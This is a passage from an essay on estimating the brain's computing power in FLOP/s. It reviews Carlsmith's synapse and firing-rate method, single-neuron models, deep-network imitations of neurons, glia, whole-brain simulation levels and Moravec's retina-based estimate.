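Some neurons can fire hundreds of times a second, but neurons in living brains usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second. The experts Carlsmith consulted tended to use averages of 1 to 10. He chose 0.1 to 1, mainly because spikes use a lot of energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that the energy supply of the cortex allows an average of only about 0.16 spikes per second. Even when all his assumptions underestimated the energy spikes use, the average came to only 0.94. He estimated that at 1.8 spikes per second, the neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

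Electrical recordings suggest higher firing rates, but they may be biased because electrodes pick up active neurons more easily than quiet ones. One estimate is that more than 90% of neurons in the cat visual cortex are nearly silent. If so, the recorded neurons could fire several times a second while the average across all neurons stays below one spike per second, which would reconcile the two kinds of evidence.

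The energy argument is the better guide to an average, though it depends on how much energy a spike is assumed to use, and Lennie's figures are for the cortex only. If the true average were 10 spikes per second, the top of the range would rise tenfold. But a spike that drives 10,000 synapses probably uses more energy than one that drives 1,000, so a brain with very many synapses may not have enough energy to sustain a high firing rate. The highest synapse counts and firing rates are therefore unlikely to occur together.

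### What it takes to reproduce one spike

The lowest estimate is one FLOP for each spike that arrives at a synapse. A computer can add the synaptic weight to a running total that represents the receiving neuron's voltage. It doesn't need to multiply, because a spike either arrives or doesn't.

The addition needn't be very precise. One study found that a synapse can hold at least 4.7 bits, which corresponds to about 26 distinguishable strengths. Other estimates are lower. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32 bits.

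Real synapses are more complicated than this because many release neurotransmitter only some of the time. The chance that a spike triggers a release ranges from under 10% at some sites to over 90% at others. Carlsmith thinks a computer could imitate this with random numbers, using little computation. Erik De Schutter, one of the neuroscientists he consulted, considered it an open question whether the brain uses the randomness in more complex ways.

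The effect of a spike also takes time to build up and fade, as channels in the receiving neuron open and close. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP for this in 2010, and enough for other work at the synapse to bring the cost to 50 FLOP per spike. His estimate for the whole brain shows what these choices do:

$$2.4 \times 10^{14}\ \text{synapses} \times 5\ \text{spikes per second} \times 50\ \text{FLOP} = 6 \times 10^{16}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

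Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers Sarpeshkar's 40 and leaves some room for whatever else the simple model misses. It is a safety margin rather than a measurement, since he says he started from one FLOP per spike and then noted what an extra factor of 10 or 100 would cover. This margin accounts for two of the four orders of magnitude in his final range.

The calculation also assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse at every time step. With steps of a millisecond, 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses need 10<sup>17</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> updates per second, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times the number of spikes. Carlsmith regards the idle updates as an inefficiency that engineers can remove, and at least one large simulation, by Ananthanarayanan and colleagues in 2009, already updated synapses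 only when a spike arrived. Skipping idle updates is reasonable for a synapse whose weight isn't changing, but less safe if chemical processes at the synapse continue between spikes and alter the effect of the next spike.

### Firing and learning

A model also has to compute when each neuron fires, which can take as many operations as everything that happens at the synapses. The brain has thousands of synapses for every neuron, but the synapse estimate counts only spikes, and a neuron fires less than once a second. Working out when it fires may mean checking it at every time step, a thousand or more times a second. These more frequent checks roughly offset the smaller number of neurons.

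Three models show the range:

- A unit of the kind used in artificial networks, updated every 10 milliseconds, takes about one FLOP per update, or 100 FLOP/s. For 10<sup>11</sup> neurons that is 10<sup>13</sup>.
- Eugene Izhikevich's simplified spiking neuron takes 13 FLOP per millisecond, or 13,000 FLOP/s, and about 10<sup>15</sup> for the brain.
- The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which tracks the currents through a neuron's membrane, takes about 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, or a little over a million FLOP/s, and about 10<sup>17</sup> for the brain.

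Carlsmith treats Izhikevich's model as a decent default and the Hodgkin–Huxley model as more than enough. This is a judgement about which details matter, and researchers have built models of a single neuron that need far more computation. The computation could also be reduced by collecting a neuron's inputs over several time steps and then working out all its spikes for that period at once, as Paul Christiano suggested.

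#### An allowance for learning

An estimate of the computing power needed to do everything a brain can do has to include learning, because brains learn new skills, even though some tasks require no learning once a person knows how to do them. Carlsmith allows up to 100 FLOP per spike at a synapse, and thinks the true number could be below one.

Some of the changes involved in learning are rare. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of the spines on dendrites appear or disappear over two weeks, so a computer could use many operations to model each change without much affecting the total. Existing synapses change strength faster. In Hebbian learning, the classic model, a synapse grows stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the two neurons it connects, and each update takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP. Gradient descent, the usual way to train artificial networks, roughly doubles the computation needed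 to run the network. A model by Benna and Fusi, in which each synapse has several interacting variables that change at different speeds, might multiply the computation by 2 to 30.

Energy use gives a rough check on how much computation learning adds. Lennie estimated that more than half the energy in the neocortex goes on ordinary signalling, which leaves less than half for everything else, including learning. If computation were proportional to energy use, including learning would less than double the total. But this isn't strong evidence, because a process that uses little energy in a cell can still take a lot of computation to simulate.

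Konrad Kording, another neuroscientist consulted, suggested that the brain might adjust its ion channels as well as its synapses. There are many more channels than synapses, so learning could require much more computation. Carlsmith counts learning among the largest uncertainties in the method, but argues that being unable to rule out a large requirement is no reason to expect one. That is reasonable, but nobody has built a system that learns as efficiently as a person does, so no one knows whether any of these learning rules that need little computation would be enough.

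#### Signals left out of the sum

The formula has no term for glia, slow chemical signals or the pores through which some neurons pass current directly to each other. Carlsmith accepts that some of these affect what the brain does, but doubts that they add much to the computing power needed to match it. Neurons release some slow chemicals very rarely; at one kind of nerve ending, it takes about 400 spikes to release a single packet. On one estimate, a nonneuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron.

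His case is weaker for the direct electrical connections. They pass signals in a fraction of a millisecond, so a model may have to update them at every time step. They would then dominate the total unless they were about a thousand times rarer than ordinary synapses. He relies mostly on the fact that neuroscientists treat them as minor.

The upper estimates for the effect of spikes, the firing of neurons and learning are each 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second, so the top of the range should be their sum, 3 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Carlsmith leaves it at 10<sup>17</sup> because the inputs are too rough for a factor of three to be meaningful.

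### A worked example: the cortex

The human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. Taking values near the middle of each range on a scale of powers of ten, suppose that each neuron has 3,000 synapses and fires 0.3 times a second, and that each spike at a synapse costs 10 FLOP:

$$1.6 \times 10^{10} \times 3{,}000 \times 0.3 \times 10 \approx 1.4 \times 10^{14}\ \text{FLOP/s}.$$

Learning takes another 10 FLOP per spike, which adds the same amount again. Using Izhikevich's model to work out when the neurons fire adds 16 billion times 13,000, or about 2.1 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. The total is roughly 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s. The first line alone would be 1.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/s with the lowest values throughout and 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s with the highest.

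The weak point is the number of synapses. At 3,000 per neuron, the cortex would have 48 trillion, but in 1997 Sarpeshkar estimated 240 trillion, or about 15,000 per neuron. His figure raises the first line fivefold, to 7 × 10<sup>14</sup>. The textbook average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron is for the whole brain, and most of the brain's neurons are outside the cortex.

### The cerebellum problem

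The cerebellum has 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, or 80%, but Carlsmith says its share of the synapses may be much smaller, without giving a figure. Most of its neurons, around 50 billion by one count, are granule cells with comparatively few synapses each, and it uses less than 10% of the brain's energy. Assuming the same number of synapses for every neuron could therefore overstate the cerebellum's share of the computing, which would come out at 80%. For illustration, if its neurons averaged 100 synapses each, it would have about 7 trillion, equal to 3% of the 240 trillion that Sarpeshkar gives for the cortex.

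Leaving out the cerebellum therefore cuts an estimate by 80% if it multiplies the neuron count by an average number of synapses per neuron, but hardly changes an estimate that starts from the total number of synapses. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* attributes 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> synapses to the cortex alone, and Carlsmith uses the same range for the whole brain, so the cerebellum's synapses make no visible difference at this level of precision.

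The problem is worse for the part of the estimate that covers firing, which depends directly on the number of neurons. If each neuron gets 13,000 FLOP/s, the cerebellum needs 9 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s and the cortex only 2 × 10<sup>14</sup>. By the same reasoning, an elephant would need three times as much computing as a person, because it has 257 billion neurons, nearly all in its cerebellum. A granule cell has few inputs and probably needs a simpler model than a large cortical neuron, so using one figure for all neurons likely overestimates the computing the cerebellum needs.

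Whether a forecaster can ignore the cerebellum depends on which abilities the estimate has to cover. A very small number of people are born without one, and according to some reports their intelligence is only mildly affected, though other researchers dispute this and some of these people have serious difficulties with movement or thinking. Carlsmith includes the cerebellum because he wants a figure for everything that brains can do, and tasks such as neurosurgery or calligraphy may depend on it. Leaving it out is easier to justify for a system that only has to write or reason, but this lowers the estimate by at most a factor of five.

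### How much does each factor matter?

The table starts from 86 billion neurons, 3,000 synapses per neuron, 0.3 spikes per second and 10 FLOP per spike at each synapse. Multiplied together, these give 7.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s for the effect of spikes at synapses. The first five rows change one input and keep the others fixed. The last two give the computing power needed for firing and for learning separately.

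| Input | Low value | High value | FLOP/s at low value | FLOP/s at high value | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neurons | 62 billion | 95 billion | 5.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 8.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.5 |
| Synapses per neuron | 1,000 | 10,000 | 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 10 |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 | 2.6 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 10 |
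| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 | 7.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 7.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 100 |
| When synapses are updated | at each spike | every millisecond | 7.7 × 10<sup>14</sup> | 2.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 3,300 |
| *Firing:* FLOP/s per neuron | 100 | 1,000,000 | 8.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> | 8.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 10,000 |
| *Learning:* FLOP per spike | under 1 | 100 | under 7.7 × 10<sup>13</sup> | 7.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> | over 100 |

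The neuron count affects the result least. Its disputed range, from the woman with the fewest neurons to the man with the most, changes the result by a factor of 1.5, while every other input changes it by a factor of ten or more. The neuron count is also the only one of these inputs that anyone has measured in whole human brains. The largest differences come from modelling choices, which can't be settled by counting cells or synapses.

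He got his range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> by multiplying all the low values together and then all the high ones. If the errors in the number of synapses, the firing rate and the number of operations per spike were independent, they would rarely all be extreme in the same direction, and the likely range would span about two and a half orders of magnitude rather than four. But this calculation assumes the method is sound, and if it isn't, the whole range could move.

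Counting parts can greatly overstate how much computing a machine does. Carlsmith applies the same method to a V100, a graphics chip with about 20 billion transistors and a clock that ticks about a billion times per second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP/s, but the chip actually performs about 10<sup>14</sup>, which is 200,000 times less. The method may also overstate the brain's computation, because many neurons seem to do overlapping work. Wärnberg and Kumar reported in 2017 that the activity of local networks with thousands of neurons can be described with only about ten variables. If a computer needed to track only those variables, the computing power required could be far lower.

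The method could also give too low a figure if neurons or synapses do more internally than the simple models assume. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing overall, though he admits that it is easier to show that some amount is enough than that it is necessary. The chip example is a good reason to doubt that brains need as much computation as a count of their parts suggests, but we can't use it to work out how much to reduce the estimate because, unlike with a transistor in a chip, we don't know what a synapse contributes to a thought.

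### Newer estimates

*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s for a human brain, ten times Carlsmith's central figure. This is the middle of a range of 10<sup>15</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> from earlier reviews. Carlsmith's range has the same top but starts a hundred times lower, which accounts for the difference. The paper gets 10<sup>15</sup> by counting only the spikes that cross synapses. That would require, for example, 10<sup>15</sup> synapses and one spike per second, which are Carlsmith's highest values for both inputs. The paper reaches the higher figures by adding what happens in the dendrites before a neuron fires, and then the slower effects of glia and chemical signals. Carlsmith thinks the slow signals add little.

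The paper puts the uncertainty in its figure at a factor of at least ten up or down, but an error in either the firing rate or the number of operations per spike could account for most of that margin by itself.

Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, estimate 6.24 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s, more than six thousand times Carlsmith's central figure. They also start from 86 billion neurons, so the neuron count can't explain the difference. Dividing their total by that count gives about 73 million FLOP/s per neuron, roughly 60 times the computation required by the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which Carlsmith already considered excessive.

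One proposal is to treat small groups of neurons, called neural spheres, as the unit of computation, with each group storing and processing information in the pattern of its spikes over time. In simulations, a group of ten neurons with every possible connection fired about 340 times a second, and two other densely connected groups averaged 76 and 167. A sparsely connected group fired a few times and then stopped.

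Small parts of a brain could briefly reach rates like these, but Lennie's energy calculation rules them out as an average for all its neurons. Ma and Guo defend their total by calculating that it would make the brain 79% as energy-efficient as the laws of physics allow, which they consider plausible after long evolution. That figure is hard to reconcile with a 1998 estimate by Laughlin and colleagues, cited in Carlsmith's report, that synapses and cells use 100,000 to 100 million times the minimum energy physically required.

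## How much computation does a single neuron need?

Carlsmith's standard range of 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s allows at most about a million FLOP/s for working out when one neuron fires. Ma and Guo's total implies 73 million, and some models of single neurons need far more. Most of the difference comes from how models treat the dendrites. A cortical neuron has thousands of synapses along these branches, and the simplest models assume the branches carry every signal to the cell body unchanged.

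### From a weighted sum to a model of every branch

The neuron model that needs the least computation is a version of the unit used in artificial networks in which the weighted sum of the inputs must exceed a threshold. It has no memory of earlier inputs.

An integrate-and-fire neuron adds a memory in the form of a voltage, *V*, which incoming spikes raise or lower and which leaks away between them:

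$$V(t) = \sum_i w_i \sum_{t_i \le t} e^{-(t-t_i)/\tau}$$

Here *w<sub>i</sub>* is the strength of synapse *i*, the *t<sub>i</sub>* are the times when spikes arrive there, and *τ* sets how long their effect lasts. If *τ* is 20 milliseconds, a spike that raises the voltage by 5 millivolts still contributes about 1.8 millivolts 20 milliseconds later. When *V* reaches the threshold, the model records a spike and resets the voltage. Every millisecond, a computer multiplies the voltage by a number slightly below one, adds the new inputs and checks the threshold. Each update takes about 5 FLOP and doesn't require going back over past spikes.

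Real neurons do things that this model can't, such as firing more and more slowly under a steady input. Izhikevich's model reproduces such behaviour with only two equations. Izhikevich claims that it differs from a class of much more detailed models only by a change of coordinates. The Hodgkin–Huxley model describes the membrane's currents, but in its basic form it gives the whole cell a single voltage, so like the simpler models it has no dendrites.

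To build a detailed compartmental model, researchers trace the branches of a real neuron, divide them into short segments, give each segment its own voltage and ion channels, and calculate the current between neighbouring segments. Hay and colleagues' 2011 model of a rat neuron has 12 ion channels in each segment of dendrite, and a computer must solve thousands of equations at once to run it.

| Model | FLOP per simulated second, one neuron | FLOP/s for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons |
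|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with a threshold, every 10 ms | 100 | 10<sup>13</sup> |
| Integrate-and-fire | 5,000 | 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> |
| Izhikevich | 13,000 | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 1.2 million | 10<sup>17</sup> |
| Ion channels along every branch | 10<sup>13</sup> (a loose guess) | 10<sup>24</sup> |

The first four rows leave out the computation needed to add up a neuron's inputs, which Carlsmith counts separately under spikes at synapses. Carlsmith inferred the last figure from the reported speed of an artificial network that imitates Hay's model, so it could be wrong by a large factor. Even so, the choice of model changes the estimate by about eleven orders of magnitude for the same number of neurons.

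### How accurate does a model have to be?

Neuroscientists test these models by comparing predicted spikes with real ones. Naud and Gerstner report in a review that simplified models predicted 60 to 82% of the predictable spikes of pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex. But experimenters in these tests usually inject current directly into the cell body, which bypasses the dendrites. Song and colleagues avoided this in 2007 by recording from rats during a memory task. Their model predicted the output of one part of the hippocampus from the spikes arriving there, with about 95% accuracy.

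Nobody knows how accurately a model must predict a neuron's output to be good enough. Carlsmith compares the problem to predicting a conversation. Someone could predict the volume, the common sounds and whose turn it is to speak, and still be unable to produce a meaningful sentence.

It's also unclear whether the timing of each spike matters or only the average rate. Barn owls encode the direction of a sound in spikes with millisecond precision or better. But when Izhikevich and Edelman added a single spike to a large simulated network, its firing pattern changed completely within half a second. Random noise constantly shifts spikes in a living brain, so a brain that depended on the exact timing of every spike would probably not work. Carlsmith guesses that rates are enough in many contexts, though not all.

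A few small circuits are understood well enough to show which biological details a simulation can leave out. One neuron in the locust helps the insect jump away from approaching objects. Its membrane appears to multiply using logarithms, but a computer could multiply directly. About 30 neurons in the stomach of crabs and their relatives produce a rhythm that drives muscles. Researchers simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of part of this circuit and found that very different synapse strengths gave much the same rhythm. However, Eve Marder, an expert on the circuit, told Carlsmith that its biophysical details also help it switch smoothly between rhythms, which most models fail to reproduce. These examples may also be unrepresentative, since the circuits people have managed to explain are likely to be the simple ones.

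### The network that imitates one neuron

The best evidence that a neuron needs much more computation comes from an experiment at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) asked how large an artificial network must be to reproduce what a neuron does with its inputs.

They started with an integrate-and-fire neuron that had 100 synapses. A network with a single hidden unit (a unit between the inputs and the output) learned to predict the neuron's spikes to the millisecond. Its learned weights also showed the exponential decay in the equation above, which is a good sign that the method finds real structure.

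They then turned to Hay's detailed model, which represents a large pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They sent random spikes to synapses all over its dendrites and recorded the model's voltage and output spikes. The networks had to predict both, millisecond by millisecond, from the incoming spikes alone. Fully connected networks, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before, failed at every depth and width the team tried. What worked was a temporal convolutional network, which applies the same weights at every moment and so can pick out patterns that unfold over time. It had seven layers with 128 units each. *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), the version published in the journal Neuron, puts the required depth at five to eight layers. ELSC's *In the Spotlight*, from the team's own research centre, translates the result into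 600 to 900 artificial neurons for one biological neuron. (Five layers of 128 units make 640, and seven make 896.)

Most of this complexity came from NMDA receptors, which open their channels fully only if the neurotransmitter is present and the voltage around them is already raised. The effect of a spike at one synapse therefore depends on recent activity at neighbouring synapses, and it lasts for tens of milliseconds. When the team removed these receptors and left only simpler ones, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units fitted the model equally well. That is still far more than the single unit needed for the integrate-and-fire neuron.

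In a separate test, four hidden units were enough to imitate one dendritic branch with nine synapses. One of them responded mainly when the inputs arrived in order from the tip of the branch towards the cell body, which shows that the extra units can help detect the order of inputs.

The seven-layer network explained 94.6% of the variation in voltage and scored 0.991 for predicting spikes. The score is the chance that the network rates a random millisecond with a spike higher than a random one without, so guessing would score 0.5. A network with a score this high can still predict many false spikes, because a neuron is silent in almost every millisecond. If it wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, it would add about two false spikes a second, more than many real neurons fire.

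#### Enough, but perhaps not necessary

To run the network, a computer has to do about 5.7 million multiply-and-add steps per simulated millisecond in the first layer and 3.4 million in the other six. Carlsmith rounds the total to 10 million. Each step counts as two FLOP, so

$$10^{7} \times 2 \times 1{,}000 = 2 \times 10^{10}\ \text{FLOP/s per neuron},$$

or 2 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s for 10<sup>11</sup> neurons. That is two million times his central estimate for the whole brain.

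The experiment shows that a network of this size is enough to imitate this model neuron to this accuracy. Beniaguev and colleagues say the size is only an upper bound, because training may miss a smaller solution and they searched only two kinds of network. They released their data so that others could look for a smaller network.

The estimate could also be lower with the same network. Each input is one when there is a spike and zero otherwise, and most are zero at any given moment. If each input received one spike a second and the computer skipped the zeros, the first layer would need fewer than 6,000 additions per millisecond instead of 5.7 million steps. The other six layers would still need 3.4 million steps, so the total would fall by a little under two-thirds. Multiplying by 10<sup>11</sup> also assumes that every neuron is as complicated as a large cortical cell, which the cerebellum's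 granule cells probably aren't. For the 16 billion cortical neurons alone, the total would be about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP/s.

The network was also trained on random input to imitate another model, rather than a neuron at work. That other model could be too simple or contain details that don't matter. ELSC says it remains open how much of this capability the brain uses. Carlsmith adds that something isn't necessarily a powerful machine just because predicting it takes one. A hurricane, for example, can't do what a supercomputer does, even though it may take a supercomputer to predict it.

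Beniaguev and colleagues propose trying to get a single neuron to perform a task that a seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for the higher figures. Paul Christiano, who advised Carlsmith, was very sceptical that a neuron could do it. The team says a neuron can change only the weights of the input layer, because the other layers represent the fixed physics of the cell. A neuron would therefore have much less freedom to learn than a seven-layer network whose layers can all be trained.

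The experiment also gives a reason to doubt the highest estimates. The network gave nearly the same output as Hay's model but ran several orders of magnitude faster, so most of the arithmetic in simulating every branch is evidently unnecessary for predicting when the cell fires.

#### What branches should cost

Dario Amodei suggested to Carlsmith that the shape of a dendrite limits how much computing it can add. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, each addition takes 1 FLOP, and each threshold-like step takes 10. A neuron without dendrites then needs 1,010 FLOP to process all its inputs once. Now divide the inputs among ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own threshold before the cell body combines the results:

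$$10 \times (100 + 10) + 10 + 10 = 1{,}120\ \text{FLOP}.$$

A dendrite's branches add only 11% to the computation. Because a dendrite has a tree structure, it can't have more branch steps than inputs, so even in the extreme case the computation rises only about twelvefold.

This comparison assumes that the computer processes all the inputs at every time step, while Carlsmith's estimate counts only the spikes that arrive. If each branch needs 11 FLOP every millisecond whether or not a spike has arrived, ten branches need 110,000 FLOP/s and a hundred need 1.1 million. A hundred branches would need about as much computation as the Hodgkin–Huxley model, which is at the top of his standard range. Several of the experts he consulted thought that a small number of branches would be enough. In 2003, Poirazi and colleagues found that a two-layer network explained 94% of the variation in a detailed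 model of a pyramidal neuron, compared with 82% for a single layer.

Moore and colleagues reported in 2017 that, in living animals, dendrites produced spikes five times as often as cell bodies during sleep and ten times as often during exploration. Spikes use a lot of energy, so these probably do something useful, which is a reason to be cautious about low estimates of the computation a neuron needs. Carlsmith considers dendrites the largest uncertainty in how much computation firing requires, but he stays with the lower range. That range seems right for a central estimate, since the deep network gives only an upper bound and simpler models do fairly well. It is much less reliable as an upper limit, because nobody has shown that a hundred simple branches can do everything a real dendrite contributes.

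### Are human neurons more complex?

Hay's model describes a rat neuron. If human neurons compute more, a neuron count doesn't measure the same thing in every species. In *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, Shapira, Aizenbud and colleagues (2025) review models based on tissue removed during epilepsy or tumour surgery. Most of the models represent pyramidal cells from layers 2 and 3 of the cortex, which are disproportionately large in humans.

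These cells have bigger dendrites than their rodent counterparts, which makes them faster. In the review's example, the dendrites of a human cell conduct about 40 times as much current as its cell body, compared with 20 times in a mouse. Charge that reaches the cell body spreads quickly into the extra membrane, so the voltage there changes sooner. Human cells can follow inputs that fluctuate 400 to 600 times a second, compared with 100 to 200 for rat cells. Signals also travel about 30% faster along the main dendrite. But the path from one human cell to the next is almost 50% longer, so the extra speed mostly makes up for the larger size.

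Human dendrites also seem to do more on their own than rat dendrites. In the models, a human cell can produce about 25 separate NMDA-driven spikes in its branches at once, compared with 14 in a rat cell. Some human dendrites respond to either of two inputs but not to both together, an operation called exclusive or, which a single standard artificial neuron can't perform. When researchers repeated the imitation experiment with cells from layers 2 and 3, networks of every depth they tried fitted the human cell less well than the rat cell.

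Shapira's coauthors include Segev and London, who also worked on the 2021 study, so this isn't independent support for its result. A network of the same depth fits the human cell worse, which shows that the cell is harder to imitate but not how much more computation it needs. The number of separate spikes gives a rough estimate. If the computation a neuron needs rises with the number of branches that can act independently, a human cell needs about 1.8 times as much as a rat cell. That difference is small compared with the ten-thousandfold range that Carlsmith allows for firing.

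The difference between human and rat neurons matters more when comparing the abilities of species. Counting each human cortical neuron as nearly two rat neurons would put people further ahead of rodents than cell counts alone do. But it wouldn't help explain the gap between people and gorillas, because the comparisons are between human neurons and those of rats and mice, and ape neurons may share the same features as human ones.

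### What do the nonneuronal cells add?

The human brain has about 85 billion nonneuronal cells, roughly as many as it has neurons. Carlsmith includes signalling by glia in his formula under "other signaling mechanisms", which he expects to add little to the total. The evidence that glia take part in signalling is strongest for astrocytes, star-shaped cells with receptors for neurotransmitters. When these receptors are active, calcium builds up inside the cell, which can then release its own transmitters and affect nearby neurons. Calcium waves can also spread between astrocytes. Mu and colleagues found in 2019 that astrocytes in zebrafish accumulate evidence that the fish's current actions aren't working, and then change its behaviour.

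Some other glia signal too. The cells that give rise to oligodendrocytes receive synapses from neurons and can produce spikes, but they make up only 2 to 3% of the cells in grey matter.

Carlsmith argues for adding only a small amount of computation for glia, partly because of how many there are. Even if an average glial cell took as much computation as an average neuron, including glia would less than double the total, and astrocytes are only about 20 to 40% of glia. Many astrocyte calcium signals also take seconds, which gives a computer more time to calculate them. Konrad Kording told Carlsmith that a factor of two is small when the whole estimate may be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

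There are also reasons to allow more computation for astrocytes. Some respond about 120 milliseconds after nearby neurons, and activity at a single synapse can set off a local response, although researchers used to think astrocytes were too slow and imprecise for this. Even a slow process can involve many variables. One study estimates that a single human astrocyte covers around two million synapses. If so, it would be wrong to assume that an astrocyte needs no more computation than a neuron.

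The figure of two million synapses per astrocyte is hard to reconcile with the cell counts. If the brain had 15 billion astrocytes with two million synapses each, they would cover 3 × 10<sup>16</sup> synapses, thirty times the highest usual estimate for the whole brain. Either many astrocytes cover each synapse, or an astrocyte typically covers far fewer than two million. If thirty astrocytes responded to every spike at a synapse, and each response took one FLOP, they would add 30 FLOP per spike. That is much more than the simplest model's one FLOP but still within the 100 that Carlsmith allows at the top of his range. Glia would raise the total well beyond that range only if their internal chemistry needed detailed simulation, and there is no good evidence that matching what a brain can do requires this.

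Zanichelli and colleagues still list glia among the features whose importance is poorly understood. They have more reason than Carlsmith to include glia, because they aim to emulate the brain.

### Levels of detail and actual simulations

Sandberg and Bostrom had emulation in mind in 2008 when they estimated the cost of simulating a whole brain at different levels of detail. Carlsmith's report gives these figures from their work:

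| What the simulation represents | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Populations of neurons | 10<sup>15</sup> |
| Spiking neurons and their synapses | 10<sup>18</sup> |
| The chemicals of the cell's metabolism | 10<sup>25</sup> |
| The states of protein complexes | 10<sup>27</sup> |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10<sup>43</sup> |

Their figure for spiking neurons is a thousand times what Carlsmith gets with Izhikevich's model, largely because they update every synapse at every time step. Their figure may even be too low by their own method, since updating 10<sup>15</sup> synapses a thousand times a second, at 10 FLOP per update, takes 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second.

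In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation, participants mostly expected the necessary level of detail to lie somewhere between spiking neurons and metabolism. The computing power required at those two levels differs by a factor of ten million, and the participants were not a random sample of neuroscientists. People who build large simulations have given figures near the requirement for spiking neurons. Ananthanarayanan and colleagues estimated in 2009 that a human-scale simulation would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s to run in real time, and Henry Markram once gave 10<sup>18</sup> for a very detailed simulation. He later gave 4 × 10<sup>29</sup> for a simulation of the brain's molecules.

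Hardware has since become powerful enough for the simpler levels. A single graphics chip can now simulate a nervous system the size of an insect's, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, and large clusters of such chips have used simplified neurons to run simulations approaching the size of a human brain. These feasibility studies show that a machine can store and update that many neurons, but not that simplified neurons are enough to do what a brain does.

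If a human-sized simulation did nothing intelligent, that wouldn't show that its neurons were too simple, because nobody knows how to connect them. No method can yet record every spike from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Recent work on young zebrafish mapped the wiring for about $100 per neuron. At that price, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Even a complete map would usually lack the molecular information needed to work out how strongly each synapse acts. Most models also leave out the slower chemical signals.

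Smaller simulations provide a better test of what simple neurons can do. Researchers have mapped the fruit fly's complete wiring, and whole-brain models of the fly reproduce the known activity of some circuits. Chris Eliasmith has built networks of integrate-and-fire neurons that recognise numbers and predict how a number sequence continues, using time steps of a millisecond. He designed these networks for their tasks and didn't copy them from a brain scan. They show that simulated neurons using a few thousand FLOP/s each can do some things people do, though conventional programs can also do these tasks without simulating neurons.

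## What do estimates say that do not start from neurons?

The functional method estimates the brain's computing power from a part of the brain whose job a program can already do without simulating neurons. Forecasters find out how many operations per second the program needs and scale up to the whole brain. Two other methods do not depend on what the parts of the brain do. The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply, and the communication method starts from the number of signals that pass between its cells.

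### From the retina to the whole brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, based his estimate on the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understand its circuits unusually well, and researchers in his field had spent thirty years writing programs that do similar work. He makes the estimate in three steps in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998).

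1. *What the retina does.* Its roughly 100 million neurons feed about a million output cells, called ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell reports on one small patch of the image and signals differences in light across space (an edge) or over time (motion). That makes a million detections per image, and the retina seems to process about ten images per second.
2. *What a program needs for the same job.* Robot vision programs take about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement.
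3. *How much bigger the brain is.* A brain of 1,500 cubic centimetres has about 100,000 times the volume of a retina.

The first two steps give the computing needed for a retina, and the third scales it up:

$$10^{6} \times 10 \times 100 = 10^{9} \qquad\qquad 10^{9} \times 10^{5} = 10^{14}\ \text{instructions per second}$$

Moravec gives the result as 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). An instruction isn't quite a FLOP, since it may only move or compare data, but the estimate is too rough for the difference to matter.

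Moravec's estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> instructions per second allows only 1,000 per second for each of 100 billion neurons, which he says is probably too few to simulate a neuron. He has in mind efficient programs that reproduce what a group of about a thousand neurons does together. The method's main attraction is that it accounts for shortcuts that can't be found by counting synapses, and it doesn't require knowing how complicated a dendrite is.

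Moravec uses chess to check his figure for the brain. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined moves at a speed equivalent to 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of that figure. Moravec finds it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth, so he takes their nearly equal skill as support for his estimate. But he has no separate evidence for that fraction. An efficiency of a third or a three-hundredth would have seemed about as plausible, and would have implied a brain a tenth as powerful or ten times as powerful. Chess is also a poor test because brains did not evolve to play it.

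#### Which ratio?

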